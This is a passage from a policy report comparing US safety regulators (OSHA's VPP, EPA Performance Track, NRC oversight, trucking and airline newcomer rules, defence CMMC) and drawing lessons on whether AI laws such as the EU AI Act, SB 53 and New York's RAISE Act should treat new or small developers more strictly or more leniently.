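OSHA had also been trying to expand the scheme by setting its regions annual targets for new sites. The number of sites, including those in state-run versions, rose from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. A regulator that measures its success by the number of companies it approves has a reason not to inspect them too closely. AI regulators could face the same temptation if they wanted to show that leading developers had joined a voluntary scheme.

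OSHA agreed to keep better records and supervise its regions more closely. Its own task force, made up almost entirely of regional and local officials, also found muddled guidance, inaccurate data and inconsistencies between regions, according to ISHN's *OSHA task force proposes 34 VPP reforms*.

Some problems remained in the 2012 financial year, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013). Of the scheme's 1,834 participants, 157 (9%) had injury rates above their industry's average for at least the two most recent years. OSHA had cited another 79 (4%) for serious violations after deaths, catastrophic injuries, complaints or referrals, and 55 of these stayed in the scheme with no change of status.

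A site with too many injuries could keep its exemption for up to six years. OSHA waited until the site's three-year average injury rate was too high, then allowed two more years to bring it down. For small companies, OSHA used the best three years out of four.

### Was OSHA too patient?

OSHA objected to the inspector general's claim that these 13% of sites were not fully protecting their workers. It said injury rates fluctuate a lot, especially at small businesses, and are only a partial measure of a safety system.

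Injury rates do fluctuate by chance, even at safe sites. Suppose an industry averages 2.4 injuries per 100 workers a year, and a site with 100 workers is half as dangerous, so we would expect 1.2. The site will still have three or more injuries, and so exceed the industry average, in about 12% of years. If OSHA uses a three-year average instead, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3%.

A three-year average is slow to show that a site has become more dangerous. If the same site became twice as dangerous as its industry, its three-year average after one bad year would only just have reached the industry's. A regulator can't avoid this trade-off between speed and reliability when the harm it counts is rare, and serious AI incidents are much rarer than workplace injuries. But random variation doesn't justify letting a site keep its exemption for another two years after OSHA has concluded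 that its rate is too high. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General accepted OSHA's reasons for using a three-year average, but said OSHA had not justified the waiting periods.

It also doesn't explain the citations. About those, OSHA replied that it had already changed its policy. Under a May 2013 memo, a site becomes "inactive" within ten days if a fatal accident or catastrophe triggers an inspection, and OSHA decides afterwards whether the site can return.

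That change seems to have helped. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2017) looked at the 23 participants that had reported a death or catastrophe between July 2013 and September 2016, and found that OSHA had followed up properly on all of them.

### Injury figures that OSHA couldn't rely on

OSHA told Congress that the average participant's injury rate was 52% below its industry's average, a figure based on the sites' own annual reports. The inspector general compared 63 of the rates OSHA had compiled with rates found on site, and 38 differed by half or more. Some differences may have been due to timing, and the 63 were not a sample that could be used to estimate the error rate for the whole scheme. However, GAO had also found discrepancies at 35% of the sampled sites that had data. One site had reported no injuries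 for a period when its true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers.

Some workers told GAO that managers used the scheme's injury-rate requirements to pressure them not to report injuries. The same problem makes hospitals' incident reports hard to interpret, but in this scheme a low reported injury rate also keeps inspectors away.

OSHA can also fail to notice that a contractor's employee died at a VPP site, because the contractor must report the death but might not mention that the site belongs to VPP. To catch such cases, OSHA needs to know which contractors work at each site. The 2017 audit found that about 12% of participants did not have to list their contractors, and that 11 of 75 sampled participants had given incomplete or unreliable information. One reported 1,478 contract workers but named none of the 97 companies that employed them.

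The auditors found no hidden deaths, and the complaint that prompted the audit proved unfounded. Still, AI incidents scattered across several companies could be as easy to miss.

### What the audits can't show

The audits show that OSHA managed VPP badly at times, but they have no comparison group, so they can't show whether approved workplaces were more dangerous than others. GAO criticised OSHA for never comparing VPP sites with similar sites outside the scheme. A 2005 Gallup study commissioned by OSHA did not settle the question, because only 34% of participants completed its questionnaire and nobody checked their answers.

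GAO's figures allow a rough comparison of deaths. The federally managed part of VPP grew from 734 sites in 2003 to 1,543 in 2008, while the average VPP site shrank from 501 workers to 408. If federal sites were of average size, they had about 500,000 workers over the period, which lasted 5.67 years:

32 / (500,000 × 5.67) ≈ 1.1 deaths per 100,000 workers a year

Nationally, GAO reports more than 5,800 worker deaths in 2007 and about 112.5 million private-sector workers, which is roughly 5 deaths per 100,000 workers, or slightly less after excluding deaths outside the private sector. So despite the 32 deaths at "exemplary" workplaces, the death rate at approved sites may have been well below the national rate.

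This doesn't show that VPP works either. The national total includes road accidents and killings, and the approved sites were in a different mix of industries. OSHA's list of deaths may have been incomplete, since GAO found one site that the regions had left off. Most importantly, sites needed low injury rates to join, so they could have been safer than average beforehand and stayed that way whatever OSHA did.

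A fair test would compare sites inside and outside the scheme that had the same earlier injury rates, using injury counts that the sites did not compile themselves. GAO has since marked its recommendation on performance measures as implemented, but better measures of the sites inside the scheme would not provide a comparison group outside it.

### VPP today

OSHA revised VPP's rules in June 2026, adding an "Elite" level open to sites with at least 15 consecutive years as a Star. OSHA will visit Elite sites only every seven or eight years. To qualify, a site must also have gone five years without a work-related employee death, a serious citation or a year of above-average injury rates, among other conditions. If it stops meeting these conditions, it should return to the normal Star schedule within 30 days and can't regain Elite status for five years.

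These conditions are much stricter than the old ones, and they address several of the auditors' complaints. But they depend heavily on injury figures that the site supplies, and OSHA will have fewer chances to check those figures. Ordinary Star sites still have the two-year plan for reducing a high injury rate.

OSHA also created an "Emeritus" level, which sites can choose after at least 25 years as a Star. These sites leave VPP with an honour, stop sending self-evaluations and go back on the lists for routine inspection. By contrast, sites with 15 years of excellence can have fewer visits. In its manual, OSHA explains both levels partly as ways to free staff to bring in more sites.

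OSHA plans to evaluate the Elite level after five years. The manual says OSHA will consider ending the level if too few sites accept or qualify, but doesn't mention injuries as a reason. OSHA could learn more by choosing half of the eligible sites at random for the longer interval and comparing injuries in the two groups.

### Performance Track and the companies that like to be seen

The EPA modelled its National Environmental Performance Track on VPP. Facilities could become members if they complied with environmental law and set themselves goals beyond it. The EPA praised members publicly and made them a low priority for routine inspection. It also relaxed some of their duties, for example by letting certain members report less often on their air pollution or keep hazardous waste on site for longer. Performance Track went further than VPP by giving well-rated organisations lighter requirements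 as well as lighter oversight.

The EPA said that Performance Track members were among the country's top environmental performers. In *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), Coglianese and Nash found no evidence for such a sweeping claim. They matched five member facilities with five similar non-members and studied each pair in detail, then surveyed a much larger number of facilities of both kinds. Their *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* describes the members as decent environmental actors that did not systematically outperform similar facilities.

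Members stood out because they valued government recognition more and sought contact with officials and community groups more actively. Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverts" rather than leaders. AI regulators could mistake this kind of outreach for maturity. A developer that publishes long safety documents, answers every questionnaire and sends its executives to summits may be more mature than its rivals, or it may only be better at government relations.

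Five pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference, and a survey can't measure pollution directly. The EPA's inspector general had found in 2007 that some members, but not all, performed better than average. The evidence therefore suggests that membership was a poor way to identify the best facilities, but not that members were no better at all. It also doesn't show whether members polluted more once the EPA inspected them less.

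Performance Track stayed small, attracting 783 facilities over its lifetime. It had 547 when the EPA closed it in March 2009, early in the Obama administration. Five organisations, including Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, accounted for 142 of those. Coglianese and Nash argue that voluntary programmes with larger rewards paradoxically have lower participation. One likely reason is that a regulator offering a valuable exemption has to be more selective about who gets it, which makes applying more work.

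RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* was more favourable. It concluded that the programme's concepts, design and implementation had "mixed success", and recommended that the EPA keep looking for approaches that could complement ordinary regulation.

### Inspecting every nuclear plant, and some of them more

From 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used something like a maturity rating to decide where to send inspectors. Its staff periodically scored each plant operator's performance in areas such as operations and maintenance. Critics complained that the scores were subjective. The NRC suspended the system in 1998 and in 2000 introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which relies more on specific evidence of what has gone wrong.

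Every operating plant gets a baseline inspection programme, however good its record, and NRC inspectors work full-time at each site. The process then has three steps.

The NRC collects its inspectors' findings and a set of performance indicators that the plants report every quarter. This evidence covers seven "cornerstones" of safety, including preventing the events that start accidents, keeping emergency systems working and preparing for emergencies.

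Next, it gives each result a colour. For many inspection findings, the colour depends on how much the fault increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

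Indicators have simpler thresholds. For instance, a plant gets a white if it has more than three unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation.

Finally, the NRC looks up the combination of colours in a table called the action matrix, which tells it how to respond. In simplified form, the matrix that it adopted after a change in 2015 works like this:

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
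|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results are green | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | One or two white results | An extra inspection to check that the plant has found and fixed the cause |
| 3 | Three white results or one yellow in the same cornerstone | A broader inspection that looks for wider causes |
| 4 | One red result, several yellows, or a problem that persists | A major inspection of the plant, including its safety culture |
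| 5 | The NRC no longer trusts the plant to operate safely | The plant may not operate |

Suppose a plant in column 1 has a backup generator that would have failed in an emergency, and the NRC rates the fault white. The plant moves to column 2, where it traditionally stays for at least a year and until it has passed the extra inspection. If the NRC then finds a yellow fault, the plant moves to column 3. Its safety duties stay the same throughout, unless the NRC orders something specific.

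So the NRC examines the organisation most thoroughly after it has evidence of trouble, whereas OSHA appraises the organisation first and then relies on the result. In the nuclear survey described earlier, sites with worse culture scores tended to get closer NRC oversight the following year, which suggests that appraisals of an organisation and evidence of trouble are related.

### How well the nuclear process works

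Plants do move between columns. Congress's auditors found in 2006 that the NRC had given 79 of 103 plants more than baseline oversight at some point since 2001. Inspectors had made more than 4,000 findings, about 97% of them green. This could mean that the plants were very safe, or that the process rarely results in a serious rating. The auditors thought that the process had improved oversight, but that the NRC had been slow to get better at spotting early signs of decline.

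The worst example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. The plant's ratings had been green, but the indicators were not designed to detect this damage, which had built up over years with inspectors on site. Partly in response, the NRC put more emphasis on safety culture in its inspections.

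Constant inspection can miss a serious danger too, as it did at Davis-Besse. Every plant is in the process, so there is no comparison group for estimating how many accidents it has prevented.

The process is still in use, but a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise it to reduce unnecessary burdens, so the baseline may become lighter for everyone.

### The three schemes compared

| | VPP | Performance Track | Reactor Oversight Process |
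|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Workplaces that apply and pass an appraisal | Facilities that applied and that the EPA accepted | Every operating nuclear power plant |
| Evidence that changes a site's status | Site visits, injury rates that sites report, deaths and citations | Compliance with the law and progress towards the facility's own goals | Inspection findings and indicators, graded by risk |
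| How quickly status can fall | Ten days after a death triggers an inspection; up to six years for high injury rates under the rules audited in 2013 | Mainly at renewal, every three years | Once the NRC settles the colour of a finding, which can take months |
| Core duties | Same as for other workplaces | Somewhat lighter for members | Same in every column |

The schemes differ most in what happens when a rating is wrong. If OSHA overrates a workplace, it also stops the routine inspections that might have revealed the mistake, and the next scheduled visit may be years away. The NRC keeps inspectors at a plant even when it rates the plant well, though they may still miss the problem, as they did at Davis-Besse.

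The NRC's approach is expensive. The agency can station inspectors at every plant because the United States has only about a hundred reactors, but OSHA could not do the same at 8.6 million worksites. A regulator could apply something like the NRC's baseline to frontier AI developers because there are few of them, but not to the many smaller companies that build products on their models.

The NRC's colour ratings would be harder for an AI regulator to copy. Nuclear engineers have detailed models of how a reactor can fail, so they can estimate how much a broken generator raises the chance of an accident. Nobody can yet calculate how much a skipped test raises the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon. An AI regulator would therefore have to grade its findings largely by judgement, and developers could make the same complaint that critics made about the NRC's old scores.

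## Should less mature developers face stricter requirements?

OSHA and the EPA asked less of organisations they trusted. A regulator could instead hold everyone to the standard duties and ask more of organisations that have not yet earned its trust.

A developer that tests its models by trying whatever attacks come to mind in the final week is a good candidate for stricter requirements. It is more likely than an experienced developer to miss a danger, because it has no record of what went wrong before. A law that requires "reasonable care" relies on judgement it may not have. If it has released only one model, the regulator also has little past conduct to judge it by, and waiting for a track record is unwise when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

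US regulators have tried versions of this idea with trucking companies, airlines and defence contractors.

### New trucking companies

A company that wants to run trucks between US states registers with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) and can start hauling freight before anyone has checked how it operates. A safety audit follows, normally within a year, and the company stays on probation for 18 months. It fails the audit automatically if it breaks any of 16 basic regulations, for example by having no drug and alcohol testing programme.

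New trucking companies crash more than established ones. FMCSA's *The New Entrant Safety Review Report to Congress* (2017) puts their 2015 crash rate 57% higher, at 3.31 per 100 vehicles against 2.10. Stowe (2024), in *New Entrant Training and Testing*, presents a later FMCSA comparison of about 174,000 companies that had completed the new entrant programme with about 697,000 established companies of similar size. In the two years after completing it, the newer companies had 8.64 crashes per 100 vehicles, against 4.26 for the others. Their small size therefore doesn't explain the gap. Neither comparison adjusts for mileage, though, and new companies may drive their trucks further.

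These companies still crashed twice as often after 18 months of extra attention. They might have crashed even more without it, but nobody can check, because the law requires an audit of every new company, leaving no unaudited group for comparison. FMCSA's own assessment found that violations fell but crash performance did not improve. In the 2014 financial year, inspectors found violations in 76% of inspections of companies in their first month and 66% in their eighteenth, compared with 58% for established companies. Some of that fall may have come from the worst companies closing. As with accredited hospitals, there was much clearer evidence of better processes than of less harm.

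FMCSA concluded that it was spreading its audits too thinly. It blamed most of the gap in crash rates on a subset of new companies that did very badly in roadside inspections. Over three or more inspections within 90 days, inspectors had ordered off the road at least half of the drivers or vehicles they checked at these companies. The subset's crash rate was 7.12, more than three times that of established companies. It would have to operate about 24% of all new companies' vehicles to explain the whole gap, but FMCSA doesn't give its size. If its share was much smaller, the other new companies also had a higher crash rate than established ones.

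Either way, a company's roadside record was a far better warning sign than how new the company was. FMCSA asked Congress to let it audit companies according to their risk instead of auditing all of them. The audits cost about $32 million a year, or roughly $1,000 each.

Training may have done more than auditing. In a trial in Montana in 2005 and 2006, 221 new companies had half a day of one-to-one training on the regulations, and some also had a practice audit. Stowe reports that they later had between 0.060 and 0.065 crashes per driver, against 0.112 at new companies that had no training. In a second trial, from 2010 to 2012, the rates were 0.067 with training and 0.085 without, a reduction of 21%. FMCSA's slides describe this as nearly 30% fewer crashes because they calculate the difference as a share of the trained companies' rate, which gives 27%.

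Both trials probably overstate the benefit of the training. The companies volunteered, and the second analysis left out 39 companies that took the training but skipped the practice audit, which may have been the least careful ones. Still, half a day of teaching costs little, and FMCSA could find out how well it works by offering it to a randomly chosen group of new companies.

Congress also told FMCSA in 2012 to make new companies pass a written exam before they start. The agency first asked for comments on the idea in 2009, and its latest target for the next step was November 2026. FreightWaves' *The Safety Audit Comes After the Trucks Are Already Rolling* sets out the dispute. Opponents say that an auditor can't examine driving logs and maintenance records until a company has some, and that an exam could become a formality. Supporters reply that a company can know before its first journey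 that it needs a drug-testing programme, even if nobody can yet tell how well it will run one.

An AI regulator would face the same limit. Before a developer's first release, it could check whether the developer has an incident log and a person with the authority to stop a launch, but not whether anyone uses the log or that authority.

### New airlines

Airlines had to pass a much harder test before starting. The US Department of Transportation judged whether a new airline's managers were competent and willing to obey the rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examined its manuals, aircraft and staff. GAO's *New Airlines Illustrate Long-Standing Problems in FAA's Inspection Program* (1996) compared 79 airlines in their first five years with 203 established ones, using records from 1990 to 1994. "Commuter" airlines mainly fly aircraft with 30 seats or fewer.

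| | New large airlines | Established large airlines | New commuter airlines | Established commuter airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 departures | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Lesser incidents per 100,000 departures | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| FAA enforcement actions per 100,000 departures | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Departures for each FAA inspection | 20.3 | 65.5 | 113.1 | 107.8 |

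New large airlines had a much higher accident rate than established ones, but the rate hardly differed between new and established commuter airlines. The new large airlines' rate of 1.35 is based on only four accidents. At the established airlines' rate, we would expect about 0.9 accidents, and chance alone would produce four or more only about 1% of the time. So the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

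The enforcement figures exaggerate the gap, because the FAA inspected new large airlines three times as often and so had more chances to find violations. Per 1,000 inspections, it took about 13 enforcement actions against new large airlines and 5 against established ones.

The incident rate of new large airlines more than tripled between their first and second years, and incidents at new commuter airlines peaked in the third year. FAA officials had no firm explanation, but suggested that the airlines had bought aircraft faster than they could train staff and organise maintenance. If they were right, a regulator should worry about rapid growth as well as inexperience. An AI developer can gain millions of users in a few weeks, much faster than it can hire and train people to investigate their complaints.

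ValuJet grew from 2 aircraft in October 1993 to 47 about two years later. In October 1994 the FAA found 35 violations at the airline. ValuJet had flown one aircraft more than 140 times with a leaking hydraulic line and another with broken locks on its cargo doors, and the fine for both was $8,500. A second detailed inspection in September 1995 found 58 violations. On 6 May 1996 a preliminary report from a special review listed 130 findings. Five days later a ValuJet aircraft crashed, killing all 110 people on board.

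The FAA afterwards recommended closer surveillance of every new airline for at least five years. That was reasonable but would not have fixed the main failure at ValuJet. The FAA already inspected new large airlines more often as a group, but GAO found no clear relationship between how often it inspected an airline and how many problems the airline had. Up to the end of 1994, ValuJet's incident rate was 40% above the average for new large airlines, yet the FAA inspected it about a third as often as the others. The FAA's own inspectors had found enough to show that something was wrong without a rating of ValuJet's maturity, and the FAA needed to act on those findings.

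### Maturity levels in defence contracts

Trucking and airline regulators used newness as a rough sign of immaturity, whereas the US Defense Department used the CMM itself. A memo from October 1999, reprinted in ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025), required an evaluation of every contractor that wrote software for the department's largest programmes. The memo calls level 3 the department's "goal", though people sometimes describe the policy as a ban on contractors below that level. A contractor that fell short could still win the work if it produced a detailed plan and schedule for fixing its weaknesses and the programme's manager approved them. The policy therefore gave immature contractors an extra duty, and quite a sensible one, because they had to fix the particular problems that the evaluation had found.

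The department's level 3 policy lasted three years. *Using CMMI with Defense Acquisition* (Jarzombek, 2002) explains that new guidance had replaced it and that officials could now consider bidders regardless of their appraisal results. The department had adopted level 3 mainly because projects at lower levels tended to run late, cost too much and contain more defects. Its survey of programme offices found that they had carried out the policy, though parts of it were unclear. Jarzombek gives no evidence on whether the software improved.

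Many programmes went on asking bidders for a maturity level even though no policy told them to. By 2007 the officials who sponsored CMMI were unhappy with the results. Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues (2007), in *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite*, list what had gone wrong:

- Suppliers worked at a lower level of maturity than the one they had achieved in their appraisal.
- Some did not use their appraised processes on new projects, or started using them late.
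- A rating never expired.
- In a large corporation, it was often unclear which part had earned the rating.

They don't say how many suppliers behaved this way, so the problem may have been rare or widespread. But they had strong reasons to defend CMMI, which makes their criticism more believable.

An AI law that dropped its extra duties once a developer reached level 3 would give developers the same incentive to reach the level and then relax. The sponsors' remedies would be useful here too. They made ratings expire after three years, stopped lead appraisers from rating their own employers and required companies to list the projects appraisers had examined. They also recommended looking at a supplier's rating in each practice area instead of its overall level.

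### When the level follows the information

The Pentagon's current scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), works differently despite its name. It sets the security that contractors need when they handle sensitive government information. Level 2 has 110 requirements. Level 3, which is meant to stop the most capable hackers, adds 24 more and, according to SecurityWeek, an assessment by government staff every three years.

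The required level depends on how sensitive the information is, not on the contractor's history. A start-up and a company that has built missiles for fifty years need the same level to handle the same drawings. The argument for this hazard-based rule is that stolen drawings do the same harm whichever company loses them, and the same is true of a stolen AI model.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, which would have required outside assessors to certify many contractors at level 2 from November. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026) notes that later stages are also on hold. Cost was one reason. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800. According to Reed Smith's *CMMC slows down*, the Pentagon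 said that compliance costs had discouraged some innovative companies from taking part.

Despite the suspension, contractors must still protect the information and report cyber incidents, and Bright Defense's *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026) says that the scheme's first phase, which relies on self-assessment, continues. So the Pentagon kept its requirements but gave up, at least for now, on independent proof that contractors meet them. This is risky with immature contractors, who are the most likely to wrongly believe that they comply.

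### New developers and immature ones

A regulator can look up a developer's age in a minute, whereas appraising its organisational maturity takes a trained team. Age also seems to be a fairly good proxy for maturity among AI developers at the moment. The three lowest-ranked companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) were all founded in 2023, and the top three are older.

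This is a pattern among a handful of companies, and it could easily change. A five-year rule like the one the FAA recommended would cover all three companies today and stop covering them in 2028, whatever they had done in the meantime. It would also not cover an old retailer that began training chatbots last month.

The airline records show how mixed a group of newcomers can be. More than half of the new airlines had no recorded incidents at all, and ten of the 29 new large airlines accounted for 74% of the enforcement actions against that group. (Some of the clean records mean little, because the airlines flew so rarely.)

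Newness is better evidence of how little the regulator knows about a company so far. That can justify watching the company closely for a while, but it is a weaker reason for extra duties, and it stops being a reason as soon as better evidence arrives. Companies can also fake newness. In the trucking industry, "chameleon carriers" shut down and reopen under another name to escape a bad record. Stricter treatment of newcomers at least makes that trick less attractive.

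### What extra duties could cost

Stricter requirements for less mature developers can protect established companies from competition. Suppose a law required developers without a track record to pay $500,000 for outside testing. A start-up with $1 million in the bank would have to spend half of it, while an established rival would pay nothing. If the cost drove out some companies that would have been safer than the incumbents, the public would lose as well.

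How much this objection matters depends on the product. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier model can afford a $500,000 test, and if it can't, it probably shouldn't release the model. The same cost would put the maker of a recipe app out of business for no good reason. So the objection is strong against extra duties for every immature developer, but fairly weak if the duties apply only to those building very dangerous systems.

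Paperwork that takes safety engineers away from testing is a problem even for companies that can afford to hire someone else to write it, because the resulting document may describe tests that nobody runs. Legislators could avoid much of this by requiring work that can reveal dangers directly, such as testing the model. A description of the company's testing philosophy almost certainly won't reveal any.

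It is harder to stop a weak developer from hiding its problems to avoid extra duties. FMCSA's roadside inspections suggest a partial answer, because a trucking company can't hide broken brakes from an inspector. A regulator could test released models itself and use those results, rather than the developer's incident log, to decide which developers need closer attention. These tests would not reveal a theft or an accident inside the company, so the regulator would still depend on the developer's honesty or on someone who works there to learn about those.

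### More detailed rules instead of more rules

Much of the case for stricter treatment is really a case for clearer instructions. A developer with poor judgement may do badly under a broad duty because it doesn't know what the duty requires, and giving it three more broad duties won't help. A law could keep the same number of duties and spell them out:

| Broad duty | Detailed rule |
|---|---|
| Test the model adequately before release. | Run these named tests on the exact version you will release, and do not release it if it fails one. |
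| Respond appropriately to reports of harm. | Log every report on the day it arrives, and have a named person investigate it within a week. |
| Take reasonable care of users' data. | Require a password for every database of users' chats, and publish an address for security warnings. |

The detailed rules are stricter in that they leave less room for choice, but they may be less work for an inexperienced developer, which no longer has to hire a lawyer to interpret "adequately". They are also easier to enforce. The rule in the last row would have prevented DeepSeek's open database, and an inspector could have checked compliance in an afternoon.

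Detailed rules suit mature developers less well, because a company with a better test than the one in the law would have to run both or use the worse one. The law could let any developer replace a detailed rule with its own method if it first showed the regulator that the method worked at least as well. Developers' choices would then largely separate the mature from the less mature, so nobody would have to give them a maturity rating. The proof should come before the method is used, because an overconfident developer might also choose its own.

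Detailed rules can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, so developers still need a broad duty to look for new ones. This is the duty an immature developer is least able to meet. More instructions won't supply the judgement it lacks, but experienced outside testers might. So for a very dangerous model, a legislator could reasonably require a developer with no record of finding new dangers to let outside testers with such a record examine the model before release.

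## Should small or new developers face lighter requirements?

Regulators of trucking and airlines were stricter with newcomers. AI laws mostly place lighter requirements on small developers, and those requirements barely depend on maturity. In the European Union, a developer's size affects its paperwork and the fines it could face. In California and New York, a developer's duties depend on its revenue and on how much computing power it used to train its models. None of these laws lightens a developer's duties just because it is new, but new companies often benefit because most of them are small.

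### Relief for small companies in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. One duty is to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for things like testing, handling data and reporting incidents. This is the closest thing in the Act to a maturity requirement. The original Act let microenterprises (roughly, companies with fewer than 10 staff and up to €2 million in annual turnover) meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way.

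The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026 and gives relief to many more companies. This is roughly how things now stand:

| Relief | Small and medium-sized companies (under 250 staff, turnover up to €50 million) | "Small mid-caps" (under 750 staff, turnover up to €150 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified quality management | Yes, unless the company has partner or linked companies | No |
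| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited uses of AI |
| Priority in any EU-level "sandbox", where developers test systems under supervision | Yes | Yes |

For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore now faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

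Small companies have the same core safety duties as everyone else. According to the text of the Act on the Future of Life Institute's website, a company that uses simplified quality management must still meet duties such as managing risks, monitoring its system after release and reporting serious incidents. The condition about partner and linked companies also makes it hard for a large company to claim the relief through a tiny subsidiary.

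As of December 2026, these high-risk duties don't yet apply to anyone. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. ACT, a trade group whose members had called the duties disproportionate for small companies, welcomes the Omnibus in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) and says it addresses several of their concerns. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time. Both could be right, since a simpler form helps a small company somewhat even if its duties are still too heavy.

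The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties took effect in August 2025. Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Its safety chapter allows smaller companies "simplified ways of compliance", such as exemption from some reporting commitments. But it ties the depth of risk assessment to the risk itself, so a small developer might file fewer reports and still have to look for the same dangers.

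ACT complained that a draft of the code promised flexibility but gave small companies no practical tools, in effect holding them to the same standards as major developers. Applying the same standards seems right for the most dangerous models. The safety chapter concerns only a "small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page.

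### Revenue and computing power in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers of developer, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

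New York has adopted the same tiers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. The table summarises the main duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

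| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Make no seriously misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of the risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
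| Report to the state on risks from using models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Help pay the regulator's costs | No | Yes |

New York will require a large developer's framework to cover its internal governance, security and incident response. Some mature practices will therefore be compulsory, but only for companies with high revenue.

The Act is also weaker on smaller developers than the table suggests. Its main penalty clause allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that hid a critical incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under that clause.

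Companies that only build products on other companies' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

New York's original version instead applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The original bill from the New York State Senate also covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation, which matters for small developers because it is a cheap way to copy some of an expensive model's abilities.

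These state laws may not last in their present form. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes a White House order calling on the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Even so, three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks by the time ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* came out.

### Why small companies might deserve relief

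Many compliance costs are fixed, or nearly so. A company needs much the same legal advice and documents for a product whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose these cost €200,000 a year for companies of any size:

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with ten staff | €1 million | 20% |
| Medium-sized company | €40 million | 0.5% |
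| Large company | €10 billion | 0.002% |

If the start-up would otherwise have made a 10% profit, the €200,000 cost turns a €100,000 profit into a €100,000 loss. The large company takes in €200,000 of revenue about every ten minutes.

The table supports relief for very small companies much more strongly than for medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extended simplified quality management from microenterprises to companies with a turnover of up to €50 million, many of which would find a cost like this a nuisance but not a threat. The true differences are probably smaller than the table shows, because bigger companies usually have more products to document and therefore higher costs.

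Lighter requirements can also protect competition. If only large companies can afford to comply, customers will have fewer developers to choose from. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a high enough threshold for computing power exempts smaller developers automatically, and Caputo (2025) adds that it puts the burden on the big companies best able to bear it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that governments have few people who understand frontier AI and should not use those people's time on companies that pose little risk.

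Finally, small companies usually have fewer users. If two chatbots each give dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, the one with a million conversations a year will do so about 10 times, and the one with ten billion about 100,000 times. A regulator that can fix only one should fix the second. But each user of the first chatbot faces the same risk. And since the argument depends on the number of users, a law could count users directly instead of counting staff.

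### When a small company is a big risk

Reach matters much less if one user is enough to cause a disaster. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a terrorist can get expert help with a biological weapon from a model, it hardly matters how many staff the developer has.

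The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized company can also include very rich ones. A company with fewer than 250 staff can qualify if its turnover is low enough, whatever its assets. So a laboratory with 100 researchers, no sales and €2 billion from investors could qualify, provided no other company owned too much of it. Under New York law, the same laboratory would be a frontier developer if it trained a big enough model, but not a large frontier developer.

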